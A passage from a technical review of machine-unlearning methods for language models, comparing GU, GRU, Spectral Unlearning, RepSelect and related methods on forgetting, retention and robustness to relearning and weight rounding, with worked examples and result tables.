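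## Correcting each training step without activations: GU, GRU and spectral updates

KUDA and UUE find safe directions from the activations that retained text produces as inputs to each weight matrix. Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), by Zhou and colleagues, does not need to record these activations. At each training step, it computes the gradient of the loss on retained text, then removes the part of the weight update that would change this loss.

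### Steps that leave the retained loss unchanged

Write all the trained weights as one long vector θ. Let g_r be the gradient of the retained loss and s a small step. Then

L_r(θ + s) ≈ L_r(θ) + g_r · s

If s is perpendicular to g_r, the retained loss stays the same to first order, meaning that only terms proportional to the square of the step remain. Each retained example has its own gradient, so a step that is safe for every example must be perpendicular to all of these gradients. If the columns of a matrix U span them, the projector P = I − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ removes whatever lies in that span. With a single retained gradient and a forget gradient g_f, this becomes

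P g_f = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Among safe steps of a given length, the one along −P g_f lowers the forget loss the most.

Take a model with two weights, a retained gradient of (1, 2) and a step size of 0.1. The table shows two possible forget gradients and the first-order changes in both losses. (GU also takes an ordinary step on the retain loss, which the table leaves out.)

| Forget gradient | Correction | Gradient used | Change in forget loss | Change in retained loss |
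|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | None | (3, −4) | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| (3, −4) | Projection | (4, −2) | −2.0 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | None | (4, 3) | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| (4, 3) | Projection | (2, −1) | −0.5 | 0 |

For (3, −4), the projection removes the damage and keeps four fifths of the forgetting. For (4, 3), the uncorrected step would have lowered both losses, and the projection removes most of that benefit.

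GU's condition restricts the forgetting update less than XΔ = 0 does. One retained gradient rules out one direction in weight space, whereas protecting one input direction of a matrix with 2,048 outputs rules out 2,048, one per output. But GU's condition only works for small steps, while XΔ = 0 works for updates of any size.

### The optimiser's measure of distance

Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by √a, where a is a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues measure lengths and angles with a diagonal matrix H built from these averages. The inner product of two vectors y and z becomes yᵀHz, and the projector becomes

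P = I − U(UᵀHU)⁻¹UᵀH

In this geometry, the gradient of the retained loss is H⁻¹g_r. Its inner product with a step s is (H⁻¹g_r)ᵀHs = g_r · s, so H cancels. The same steps are therefore safe under any measure of distance, and the measure affects only which of them is steepest.

This works only if U contains the vectors H⁻¹g_r. In general, g_r and H⁻¹g_r lead to different sets of safe steps, although Zhou and colleagues remark that the sets are the same. Their algorithm has the same problem. It divides both gradients by √a, projects, multiplies the result by √a and passes it to Adam, which divides by √a again. If we ignore momentum, the final step is perpendicular to g_r/√a rather than to g_r.

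In the example, let √a be (1, 2). The rescaled gradients are (1, 1) for the retain set and (3, −2) for the forget set. Adam alone steps along −(3, −2), which raises the retained loss by 0.10. With the projection, it steps along −(2.5, −2.5), which raises the retained loss by 0.25, so the correction increases the damage.

The choice of distance mattered little in experiments. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama with SimNPO as the source method, switching from ordinary distances to Adam's raised retained extraction strength from 0.76 to 0.78 and lowered the forget score from 0.21 to 0.17.

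### Why one safe step does not make a safe run

Even an exact projection protects the retained loss only for a single small step. Suppose the retained loss is (x² + y²)/2 and the weights start at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. A step of length 0.1 perpendicular to the gradient adds 0.01 to x² + y², by Pythagoras' theorem. After 100 such steps the loss has doubled to 1.0, and after 1,000 it is 5.5, although every step was perpendicular to the gradient at its starting point.

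Shorter steps raise the loss less over the same distance. Covering the distance of the first 100 steps in 1,000 steps of length 0.01 would raise it by only 0.05. Zhou and colleagues derive a bound of the same form, in which the possible rise in retained loss from one projected step grows with the square of the step size. They also show that a step on the retain loss can more than offset this rise if the step size is small enough. They do not bound the total rise over a whole run.

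Their implementation takes several shortcuts that weaken the protection further:

- It projects only the last few transformer blocks, the final normalisation and the output layer, so changes to earlier blocks go uncorrected.
- It stores a small number of retained gradients for each weight tensor, far fewer than there are retained examples.
- It computes these gradients from the difference between the current and original models' output probabilities. Before the first step the models are identical and this gradient is zero, so there is nothing to project away.

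The implementation also has a rule meant to keep the helpful part of gradients such as (4, 3), but the printed version has the wrong sign. It keeps the part of the forget gradient that points against the retained gradient and so raises the retained loss, capped at half the length of the projected gradient. In the example with ordinary distances, this rule would restore (3, −4) in full and still reduce (4, 3) to (2, −1). If the released code follows the printed rule, GU puts back some of the damage it is meant to remove.

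### GRU: correcting only the steps that conflict

Gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), from 2025, adapts an idea from continual learning. For each step, it looks for the gradient g that is closest to the original unlearning gradient g_u and satisfies

g · g_r ≥ 0

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so this condition means that, to first order, the retained loss does not rise. If g_u already meets the condition, GRU leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, GRU applies the projection for a single retained gradient. In the example, it would replace (3, −4) with (4, −2) and leave (4, 3) unchanged.

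GRU thus permits half of all directions, whereas GU's projection permits only those perpendicular to the stored gradients. GRU uses a single gradient g_r, averaged over recent batches of retained text with a moving average, so it protects only the average loss, and a step may still harm some retained examples if it helps others enough. GRU also caps the length of the corrected gradient, because the first-order estimate is less reliable for long steps. It does not adjust for Adam's rescaling.

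The theorems in *GRU* rest on strong assumptions. The proof that GRU still reaches a local minimum of the forget loss requires that loss to have a lower bound, which the gradient ascent loss lacks. Under another theorem, a corrected step leaves the retained loss no higher than an uncorrected step would. This theorem requires the curvature of the retained loss along the uncorrected step to be at least sin²φ times its maximum curvature in any direction, where φ is the angle between g_u and g_r. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, sin²φ is close to 1, so the curvature along the step must be close to the maximum.

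In its paper's tests on TOFU, GRU improved both forget quality and model utility for five source methods. With gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B and 5 per cent of the authors removed, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality rose from −16.9 to −3.5, still well below −1.3, the logarithm of the 0.05 threshold. On MUSE and WMDP, some of the gains in retention came with slightly weaker forgetting. The team tuned GRU on validation data, trying 12 values for the moving average and 7 for the length cap.

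A variant called TRU works without retained data. It fine-tunes the model on part of the forget set, corrects the resulting task vector so that it does not harm the rest of the forget set, and then subtracts it. When 10 per cent of the authors were removed from Llama-2-7B, utility fell from 0.63 to 0.47 with TRU and to 0.29 with NPO. TRU also had better forget quality.

### GU's own results

Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight source methods on TOFU, using three sizes of Llama and three sizes of forget set. Retained extraction strength rose in 66 of the 72 settings, and model utility rose in 62. The forget score fell in 38 settings, stayed the same in 13 and rose in 21.

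The gains depend heavily on the source method. On the 3-billion-parameter model, GU raised UNDIAL's average retained score from 0.37 to 0.75. With SimNPO on the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 per cent of the authors removed, retention barely changed, but the forget score fell from 0.310 to 0.118. GU added 1 to 3 per cent to the running time in tests on the smallest model, and less than 5 per cent to peak memory.

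On MUSE, GU raised retained ROUGE in 10 of 14 comparisons, but by more than 0.02 in only three. Adding GU to SimNPO on the books raised ROUGE from 0.510 to 0.598 and lowered the forget score from 0.141 to 0.081. GradDiff destroyed all retained knowledge of the books with or without GU.

On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GU lowered hazardous accuracy for four of seven methods, but never by more than half a percentage point. The largest change was an increase with WGA, from 24.6 to 38.2 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent before unlearning. WGA's MMLU accuracy also rose, from 25.5 to 55.0 per cent, so GU prevented the model's collapse here by undoing much of the unlearning.

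### The conflicting rerun

Zhang and colleagues also tested GU and GRU, with and without SAGE, on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Adding GU lowered retained extraction strength in eight of their nine settings. The next table compares their results with those of Zhou and colleagues for two source methods. Each cell gives the retained score without GU, then with it.

| Source method | Authors removed | Zhou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
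|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 1% | 0.546 → 0.618 | 0.683 → 0.677 |
| WGA | 5% | 0.489 → 0.521 | 0.555 → 0.504 |
| WGA | 10% | 0.447 → 0.483 | 0.627 → 0.592 |
| DPO | 1% | 0.339 → 0.344 | 0.575 → 0.577 |
| DPO | 5% | 0.211 → 0.224 | 0.235 → 0.208 |
| DPO | 10% | 0.263 → 0.279 | 0.316 → 0.293 |

In the rerun, GU lowered the retained score of NPO, the third source method, for all three forget sets. In Zhou and colleagues' results on their 3-billion-parameter model, GU raised NPO's retained score for two forget sets and lowered it for the third.

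The two teams used the same benchmark software and the same size of model, but their runs differ even without GU. Before unlearning, the model's retained score was about 0.65 in one paper and 0.736 in the other. WGA and DPO also did less damage in the rerun, so GU had less damage to prevent. GU also has many settings, including how many gradients it stores, how often it refreshes them and how many blocks it projects.

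Chance is unlikely to explain the whole conflict. When Zhou and colleagues repeated one SimNPO run with different random seeds, scores varied by about 0.01, but six of the eight drops in the rerun exceed 0.02. Each team also had its own method to promote. No third team appears to have resolved the conflict by early December 2026, so it is still unclear when GU helps.

The next table gives averages over the three forget sets in the rerun. The last column is the average forget score over all nine settings.

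| Correction | WGA, retained | NPO, retained | DPO, retained | Forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.306 | 0.375 | 0.135 |
| GU | 0.591 | 0.283 | 0.359 | 0.144 |
| GRU | 0.622 | 0.304 | 0.376 | 0.134 |
| SAGE | 0.706 | 0.359 | 0.477 | 0.126 |
| GU, then SAGE | 0.608 | 0.330 | 0.448 | 0.136 |
| GRU, then SAGE | 0.655 | 0.361 | 0.480 | 0.129 |

Adding SAGE after GU improved retention in eight of nine settings, so training with GU had left damage that a later correction could repair. But SAGE alone did better than the combination in eight of nine. Like the rest of the rerun, this comparison is weakened by the possibility that GU was poorly tuned, which would produce the same pattern.

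GRU changed the retained score by at most 0.008 in any setting, possibly because a source method with its own retain loss leaves GRU little to correct. In the two-weight example, adding the retained gradient (1, 2) to (3, −4) already gives (4, −2), which no longer conflicts with the retained loss. The DPO results are weak evidence because DPO had already destroyed most of the model's utility on the two larger forget sets.

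### Spectral Unlearning: giving every direction of a step the same size

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, change how a step treats the gradient's own directions. Released in November, their method works with any of the usual unlearning losses. For a weight matrix with gradient G, a small step Δ changes the loss by about the sum of the products of matching entries in G and Δ. The best step depends on which measure of its size the developer limits:

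- A limit on the sum of squared entries gives a step along −G, as in plain gradient descent.
- A limit on the largest entry gives a step of equal size in every entry, with signs opposite to those of G. Adam behaves roughly like this.
- A limit on the largest singular value gives −UVᵀ, where G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the gradient.

The matrix UVᵀ, the polar factor of G, keeps the gradient's singular directions but replaces every singular value with 1. The change in loss is Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢᵀΔvᵢ. If no singular value of Δ exceeds 1, each term is at least −σᵢ. Setting Δ = −UVᵀ reaches this minimum in every term, so it is the best choice under the last limit.

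Choi and colleagues argue that this limit suits transformers, which rescale token vectors to a standard size before most weight matrices. When input vectors have a fixed length, the largest singular value of a step determines how far the step can move any token's output.

For example, the 2 by 2 gradient with rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) has singular value 10 for inputs along (1, 1) and 1 for inputs along (1, −1). The table shows the matrix that each method multiplies by minus the learning rate, and what this matrix does to the two inputs.

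| Matrix | Rows | Singular values | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5.5, 4.5), (4.5, 5.5) | 10 and 1 | (10, 10) | (1, −1) |
| Signs of the gradient | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Polar factor | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Spectral Unlearning works with the singular values of the training step, whereas SAGE works with those of X, the inputs from retained text. Spectral Unlearning never examines X, so retained text affects the step only through the retain loss. Suppose we enlarge the polar factor until its squared size matches the gradient's. The squared change in output then falls from 100 to 50.5 for a retained input of length 1 along (1, 1), but rises from 1 to 50.5 for one along (1, −1). Whether the polar factor protects retained text therefore depends on the directions of that text's inputs.

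Equalizing the singular values may still help on average because it reduces the influence of the strongest directions of a forget gradient. These directions combine contributions from many tokens, so they may reflect grammar and common phrases that retained text shares. By contrast, DG-Hard, Abro and Tahir's repair for ordinary fine-tuning, deletes the weakest directions of a finished update as noise.

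Decomposing every matrix exactly at every step would take too long, so Choi and colleagues test three existing optimisers as approximations. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps, divides the result by its overall size, and applies X → 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX five times. In the example, this reduces the ratio of the singular values from 10 to about 1.5. KLShampoo and SOAP track how the entries of the gradient vary together. SOAP uses this to rotate the gradient and then applies an Adam-style step, so the singular values of its update need not be equal.

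### Results of Spectral Unlearning

On TOFU, Choi and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the forgetting, privacy and utility scores. They tuned the learning rate separately for every combination of loss and optimiser, including the baselines. Each cell below gives this mean first with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, then with SOAP.

| Llama model | Authors removed | GradDiff | NPO | RMU | Retrained |
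|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5% | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 1B | 10% | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3B | 5% | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3B | 10% | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.74 |

SOAP was also less sensitive to the learning rate, which matters to a developer who cannot tune it for every request. In one setting, RMU with SOAP matches the retrained model's combined score of 0.74, but its privacy score is 0.85, compared with 1.00 for the retrained model. The combined scores are equal because RMU forgets more than retraining does, which offsets its lower privacy score.

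These results support SOAP more than they support making singular values equal. Muon approximates the polar factor UVᵀ most directly, but its average score over the 12 settings is only 0.004 above that of Sophia, an optimiser that treats each weight separately. SOAP's average is 0.035 above Sophia's. Choi and colleagues consider SOAP the closest approximation because it estimated most accurately how gradient entries vary together, but that does not show that its steps are closest to UVᵀ.

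The next table compares AdamW with SOAP on real knowledge, in per cent. The RWKU runs used an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the WMDP runs used Zephyr. "Neighbours" are questions about facts closely related to the forgotten people.

| Loss | RWKU, forgotten people | RWKU, neighbours | WMDP, biology | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU, WMDP runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69.1 | 81.9 | 63.9 | 42.7 | 58.8 |
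| GradDiff | 11.3 → 14.6 | 56.6 → 65.4 | 29.2 → 27.9 | 25.7 → 24.7 | 45.3 → 50.8 |
| NPO | 32.5 → 20.3 | 75.2 → 73.3 | 51.2 → 40.9 | 33.8 → 31.8 | 54.2 → 55.8 |
| RMU | 10.4 → 9.2 | 45.6 → 58.8 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 27.2 → 25.8 | 53.9 → 54.8 |

On WMDP, SOAP improved both forgetting and general ability for all three losses. On RWKU, the gain was clearest with RMU, where accuracy on neighbouring facts rose by 13 points and forgetting was slightly stronger. With GradDiff, SOAP preserved more neighbouring facts but weakened forgetting, while with NPO it strengthened forgetting but preserved slightly fewer neighbouring facts.

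Choi and colleagues also measured how far RMU moved the model's activations on TOFU. RMU moved activations for forget text farther with SOAP than with AdamW, but moved those for retained text about as far with either. An optimiser can therefore make unlearning more selective without using the geometry of retained activations. Their comparisons do not include GU, GRU or SAGE, and nobody appears to have tested SAGE on an update from SOAP.

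SOAP also made forgotten answers harder to recover. After making each model unlearn 10 per cent of the authors, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned it on a random tenth of the forget set. For all three losses, extraction strength ended lower with SOAP than with AdamW, and the model trained with NPO and SOAP stayed close to one that had never learned the answers.

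## Avoiding shared directions so that forgetting lasts: RepSelect

An unlearned model can pass every test of forgetting and still relearn the removed knowledge after a little fine-tuning. This matters most for models with open weights, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer cannot withdraw them. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that this weakness and the damage to retained knowledge have the same cause: ordinary unlearning mostly changes weights along directions shared by the text to be forgotten and the text to be retained, and later fine-tuning works along the same directions. Their method, RepSelect (representation selectivity), largely keeps its update out of these shared directions.

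### Where unlearning and relearning change the weights

Sondej and colleagues ran forget text through the model and found, for each feed-forward matrix, the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also measured how much the inputs from retained text vary along those directions. The table shows the results for layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, with hazardous biology as the forget set and ordinary biology web pages as the retain set.

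| Directions, strongest first | Share of forget variance (%) | Share of retained variance (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Retained text has over 12 times as much variance per direction in the top ten directions as in the last hundred, so a change along the top directions affects retained outputs most. Sondej and colleagues state that the top 50 directions hold 36.4 per cent of the retained variance, but the table shows only 14.4 per cent in the top 100. The higher figure is probably a share of the variance within the 400 directions they analysed.

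They next computed how much of each update's squared size within these 400 directions falls in the top 50. An update spread evenly across the 400 directions would have 12.5 per cent there. Updates from four ordinary unlearning methods (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL) had 33 to 41 per cent, and the update from 50 steps of fine-tuning on forget text had 34 per cent. RepSelect's update had about 6 per cent.

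This match between unlearning and fine-tuning is expected, since both build their updates from the same forget inputs, and it doesn't prove that the shared directions cause relearning. A better test restricted the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the weaker bands generally produced more forgetting, and later fine-tuning reversed less of it. For Qwen3.5-9B with answers about animal abuse, updates in the stronger bands seemed to produce more forgetting at first, but fine-tuning reversed more of it.

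The evidence that weak directions are specific to the forget set is less clear. The strongest directions respond to common words and broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and many weak ones respond to narrow technical details. But one weak direction in Qwen3-8B responded strongly to the basic fact that the whooping cough pathogen is a bacterium. The ratios in the table suggest the opposite pattern, because forget text outweighs retained text most in the ten strongest directions.

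It can still be better to update the weak directions because there are so many of them. Suppose the squared size of the forget gradient along each direction is proportional to the forget variance there. Then, for a fixed, small retained response, the best update gets forgetting from each direction in proportion to that direction's ratio. The top ten directions contribute 10 × 4.3 = 43 units, while directions 101 to 400 contribute 200 × 1.8 + 100 × 1.4 = 500. An update can therefore avoid the strongest directions while losing little forgetting.

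### How RepSelect computes its update

RepSelect changes only the feed-forward matrices, in four steps:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour more clearly.
2. With the adapter in place, add up the gradients over the whole forget set without changing the weights.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of each accumulated gradient and damp its 512 strongest components, on both the input side and the output side.
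4. Discard the adapter and change the original weights once, by the damped gradient times a step size.

The adapter matters most for behaviour that the model rarely shows, because the gradient might otherwise target something harmless. Leaving it out made little difference on hazardous knowledge but reduced the gain on the other datasets by 14 to 66 per cent.

To write the damping as a formula, let v₁, …, v_k be the strongest input directions of the accumulated gradient and s₁, …, s_k its singular values, in decreasing order. RepSelect replaces each module input x with

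x′ = x − Σᵢ (1 − s_k/sᵢ)(x·vᵢ)vᵢ

so the part along vᵢ shrinks to s_k/sᵢ of its size. The last of the k directions and everything outside them stay the same. RepSelect treats the output gradients in the same way. Since the accumulated gradient is a sum of products of inputs and output gradients, the developer can apply both corrections directly to the finished sum.

Suppose the gradient's three strongest components have singular values of 100, 10 and 1. Damping on one side makes all three equal to 1, much like the polar factor in Spectral Unlearning. Damping on the second side as well changes them to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the strongest component becomes the weakest of the three. This version uses only forget text to find the directions to avoid.

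Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that finds them from the gradient on retained text and divides by the squares of the singular values. To see why, let C_x be the average of xᵀx over retained inputs and C_g the average of gᵀg over the output gradients of the retained loss. If inputs and output gradients vary independently, an update Δ raises the retained loss by roughly

½ tr(C_g Δᵀ C_x Δ)

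once first-order effects are set aside. Let G be the forget gradient. Among updates that cause the same rise, the one that changes the forget loss most satisfies G = μC_xΔC_g for some constant μ, so

Δ ∝ C_x⁻¹ G C_g⁻¹

The best update therefore divides each input direction by its retained energy and each output direction by its average squared gradient. The squared singular values of the retained gradient approximate both quantities. The input-side division is close to SAGE's filter, because 1/(1 + λσ²) is nearly 1/(λσ²) when λσ² is large. SAGE has no correction on the output side.

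In ablations, the variant was best or close to best on every combination of model and dataset. For example, when both versions divided by squares, the probability of the correct answer on facts about famous people in Qwen3.5-9B after relearning was 23.8 per cent with retained directions and 37.5 per cent with forget directions. The main results come from the original version.

### Why RepSelect filters directions and not single weights

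A simpler way to limit damage is to block changes to individual weights. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, an earlier progress report on this line of research, describes a method that changes a weight only if its forget and retain gradients have the same sign. This method worked better than making the whole update perpendicular to the retain gradient, which helped but did "not go far enough".

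An experiment by Sondej and colleagues shows why filtering single weights misses some of the damage. They computed the update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France, then checked how it affected three other statements:

- A paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris", which the model should also forget.
- The capital of Spain, which it should keep.
- The capital of Italy, which served as a control to decide what to block.

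When they blocked the individual weights that affected the Italian fact, the Spanish fact was damaged much less, but some damage remained because the two facts did not depend on exactly the same weights. The damage formed stripes along whole rows and columns of the matrix, as expected when an update is made of products of inputs and output gradients. Blocking whole rows and columns reduced the damage from 33 to 5 per cent of the intended forgetting.

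This result comes from part of one weight matrix and one forgotten fact, so it illustrates a mechanism but is too narrow to rank methods. It suggests a weakness in methods such as GU, which use gradients on some retained examples to protect others. A filter on inputs and output gradients can generalize better to examples outside the sample, because related facts share whole directions more reliably than single weights.

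### Results at equal disruption

An unlearning method can usually make a model forget more by damaging it more, so Sondej and colleagues set the same limit on disruption for every method. They measured disruption as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and unlearned models on 128 passages from WikiText. They stopped each run once the divergence passed 0.01 and counted only checkpoints within that limit.

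The researchers tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with five forget sets. Three covered knowledge (hazardous biology, cybersecurity, and facts about famous people) and two covered tendencies (harmful answers about animal abuse, and flattery of users). They left out the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks because knowledge recently added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove permanently.

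After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on held-out text similar to the forget set. They recorded the highest probability the model gave to the unwanted answers at any epoch, using test questions separate from that text. Each method had 30 tuning trials per model and forget set, and the main figures average the ten best.

In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines, with a median of 10. It kept its advantage in a comparison of the median trials. The next table shows the average probability per token of the correct answer, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology.

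| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned on related hazardous text | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned on WikiText | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

After fine-tuning on hazardous text, RepSelect is 13.0 points below the original model and NPO is 2.0 points below. Much of this gap existed before the fine-tuning, because NPO had hardly unlearned anything within the budget. The table therefore supports the claim that RepSelect forgets more for the same disruption more strongly than the claim that its forgetting lasts longer. Still, NPO lost about half of its small effect to the fine-tuning, while RepSelect lost about an eighth.

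The strict budget does not explain the ranking. When Sondej and colleagues raised the budget from 0.003 to 0.3 on this dataset, the baselines stayed above 11 per cent after relearning, while RepSelect fell from 7.7 to 0.5 per cent. But at the loosest budget, RepSelect also reduced MMLU accuracy from 71 to 49 per cent.

RepSelect also withstood prompts containing five hazardous questions with their answers. In a separate test on biology, such prompts raised NPO's answer probability from 13.9 to 51.1 per cent, almost the original model's 51.7, while RepSelect's stayed at 0.1. Fine-tuning mainly in RepSelect's own directions recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

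Tendencies were harder to remove. In Llama, the probability of harmful answers about animal abuse was 15.6 per cent before any fine-tuning, 12.8 per cent after RepSelect and 17.8 per cent after relearning. Sondej and colleagues compare relearned models with an original model given the same fine-tuning, and by that measure RepSelect reduced the probability by about 13 per cent per token. They point out that over a 50-token answer this compounds to about a thousandth of the original probability. But that is the probability of one exact wording, and a model can express the same harmful advice in many ways.

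At the standard budget, MMLU accuracy fell by at most half a point across the three models in the biology and animal abuse tests. But Ataee and Triantafillou found with NPO that MMLU and Wikipedia text can both miss most of the damage close to the target. Two methods with the same divergence on WikiText may therefore damage neighbouring knowledge by different amounts.

Sondej and colleagues tested the effect on harmless knowledge close to the biology forget set by having the model continue 57 passages of ordinary biology text. ROUGE fell only from 31.3 to 30.8 per cent. Questions about rarely mentioned harmless facts would be a harder test, because such facts may depend on the weak directions that RepSelect changes. The comparison with five baselines also leaves out methods, such as KUDA, that restrict an update to protect retained text.

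### Whether weak directions explain lasting forgetting

Sondej and colleagues offer a proof that fine-tuning and RepSelect interfere little with each other. If fine-tuning changes the weights in proportion to the forget gradient, and RepSelect avoids the top k directions completely, the two can overlap only in the part of the gradient outside those directions. That part is small when the top directions hold most of the gradient's energy.

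Fine-tuning can restore an answer without reversing the weight changes that removed it. Suppose a module has one output, and two forgotten facts give it the inputs A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both inputs use the first coordinate, and each also uses one that the other doesn't. Unlearning shifts A's output by 3.0, and someone then fine-tunes on A alone by gradient descent until A's output returns to its original value. This adds −3A = (−2.4, −1.8, 0) to the weights, which moves B's output by −1.92.

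| Unlearning update | Shift in B's output after unlearning | Shift after relearning A |
|---|---|---|
| (3.75, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 1.08 |
| (0, 5, 5) | 3.0 | 1.08 |
| (0, 5, −5) | −3.0 | −4.92 |

The second update avoids the shared coordinate entirely, yet relearning A restores B as much as it does after the first update. Only the third update keeps B forgotten, because it shifts the two facts in opposite ways, so the correction for A does not undo the shift in B. In this simple model, avoiding shared directions makes forgetting last only if it also makes the shifts differ from fact to fact.

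Weak directions may well have this effect. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that they carry details that vary between examples, so the gradients from a batch of relearning text largely cancel there. They also estimate how quickly fine-tuning reverses a change along direction i. After T steps, the recovered share is about

1 − exp(−cσᵢ²T)

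where σᵢ² is the variance of forget activations along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the weaker one has recovered only 4.5 per cent by the time the stronger one reaches 99 per cent. The formula assumes that the model behaves linearly during training.

Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern. Gradient ascent changed the activations mostly along the strongest directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along weak directions. The same pattern appeared with NPO, RMU and other losses.

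Xiao and colleagues then built a method, minor component unlearning (MCU), that removes the strongest directions from the activations before computing the forget loss. They added it to CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that filters gradients much as RepSelect does. On cybersecurity questions, they also tried removing other sets of 32 directions. The scores are the average probability of the correct option, and guessing gives 25 per cent.

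| Directions removed from the loss | Before relearning (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 strongest | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Next 32 | 19.6 | 36.9 |
| 32 random | 19.9 | 37.6 |

Removing the strongest directions left less for relearning to recover, even though that model had forgotten less at first, so the choice of directions clearly matters. In a comparison with nearly equal starting scores, relearning raised the score from 23.6 to 38.9 per cent with CIR alone and from 23.9 to 32.6 per cent with MCU added.

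MCU helps much less without the gradient filter. With a loss that pushes feed-forward outputs away from their original values, the score after relearning was 55.8 per cent. Adding MCU lowered it to 52.0, while adding CIR instead lowered it to 37.2. Combining CIR with training that makes forgetting less sensitive to small weight changes gave 28.5, lower than CIR with MCU, though CIR with MCU did better on the other two datasets. Methods other than avoiding strong directions can therefore also make forgetting last longer.

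It may also only delay recovery. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several methods, including its own selective method, LOCUS, starting each from about 40 per cent accuracy on WMDP. Accuracy generally recovered more slowly with LOCUS, but it still rose substantially with more fine-tuning.

### What this means for correcting a finished update

SAGE shrinks the parts of an update that lie along strong retained directions. If fine-tuning reverses those parts most easily, the forgetting that remains after SAGE might last longer. Zhang and colleagues did not test relearning, and RepSelect's results don't show whether this happens because RepSelect chooses its directions before it changes any weights. SAGE works on a finished update, which may contain little forgetting outside the shared directions.

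In the nearest direct test, *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) applied a null-space projection to an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had already unlearned 10 per cent of the TOFU authors with GradDiff. Accuracy on the forget set rose from 0.8 to 59.5 per cent, about the same as for methods in the paper that had barely unlearned anything. The projection had removed almost all of the forgetting along with the shared directions. SAGE is less exposed to this failure because it leaves directions outside its energy threshold alone and rescales what remains to restore forgetting.

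*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar risk when deletion requests arrive one after another. If several forget sets change the model through the same subspace, later training that reduces the total change in that subspace also weakens the earlier forgetting. A correction that removes shared directions could weaken it in one step.

To test whether SAGE makes forgetting more durable, researchers would have to start with a source model and a corrected model that have forgotten equally, fine-tune both on the same text, and compare the results. Otherwise, a model that had forgotten more at first could look more durable just because it had more to relearn.

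Rounding the weights poses a different problem. With 4-bit storage, each weight takes one of 16 values. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that if unlearning changes a weight by less than half the gap between these values, the old and new weights will often round to the same number. Unlearning updates are often this small because, as *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes, developers use low learning rates to protect retained abilities. A correction that shrinks the update could leave even more weights unchanged after rounding.

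Small weight changes can still have an effect after rounding. Suppose the rounded values are 0.1 apart and unlearning raises every weight by 0.01. If the weights lie at random positions between the rounding boundaries, about 10 per cent of them cross a boundary and move by the full 0.1, while the rest don't change. The average change is still 0.01, but rounding has added noise to the update. Forgetting survives if the combined effect of many weights is large compared with that noise. With 8 bits, the gap between rounded values is about 16 times smaller than with 4 bits, so the noise is much weaker.

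This may be why experiments disagree. RepSelect's forgetting survived 4-bit and 8-bit rounding, as did KUDA's, although Fang and colleagues found some loss of general ability at 4 bits. *SPACE* (2026) uses null-space projection to remove fruit and vegetable concepts from a model that reads images, and 4-bit rounding raised the model's accuracy on those concepts from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent. So an update restricted to certain directions can survive rounding, but these updates came from training under the restriction, not from a later correction.

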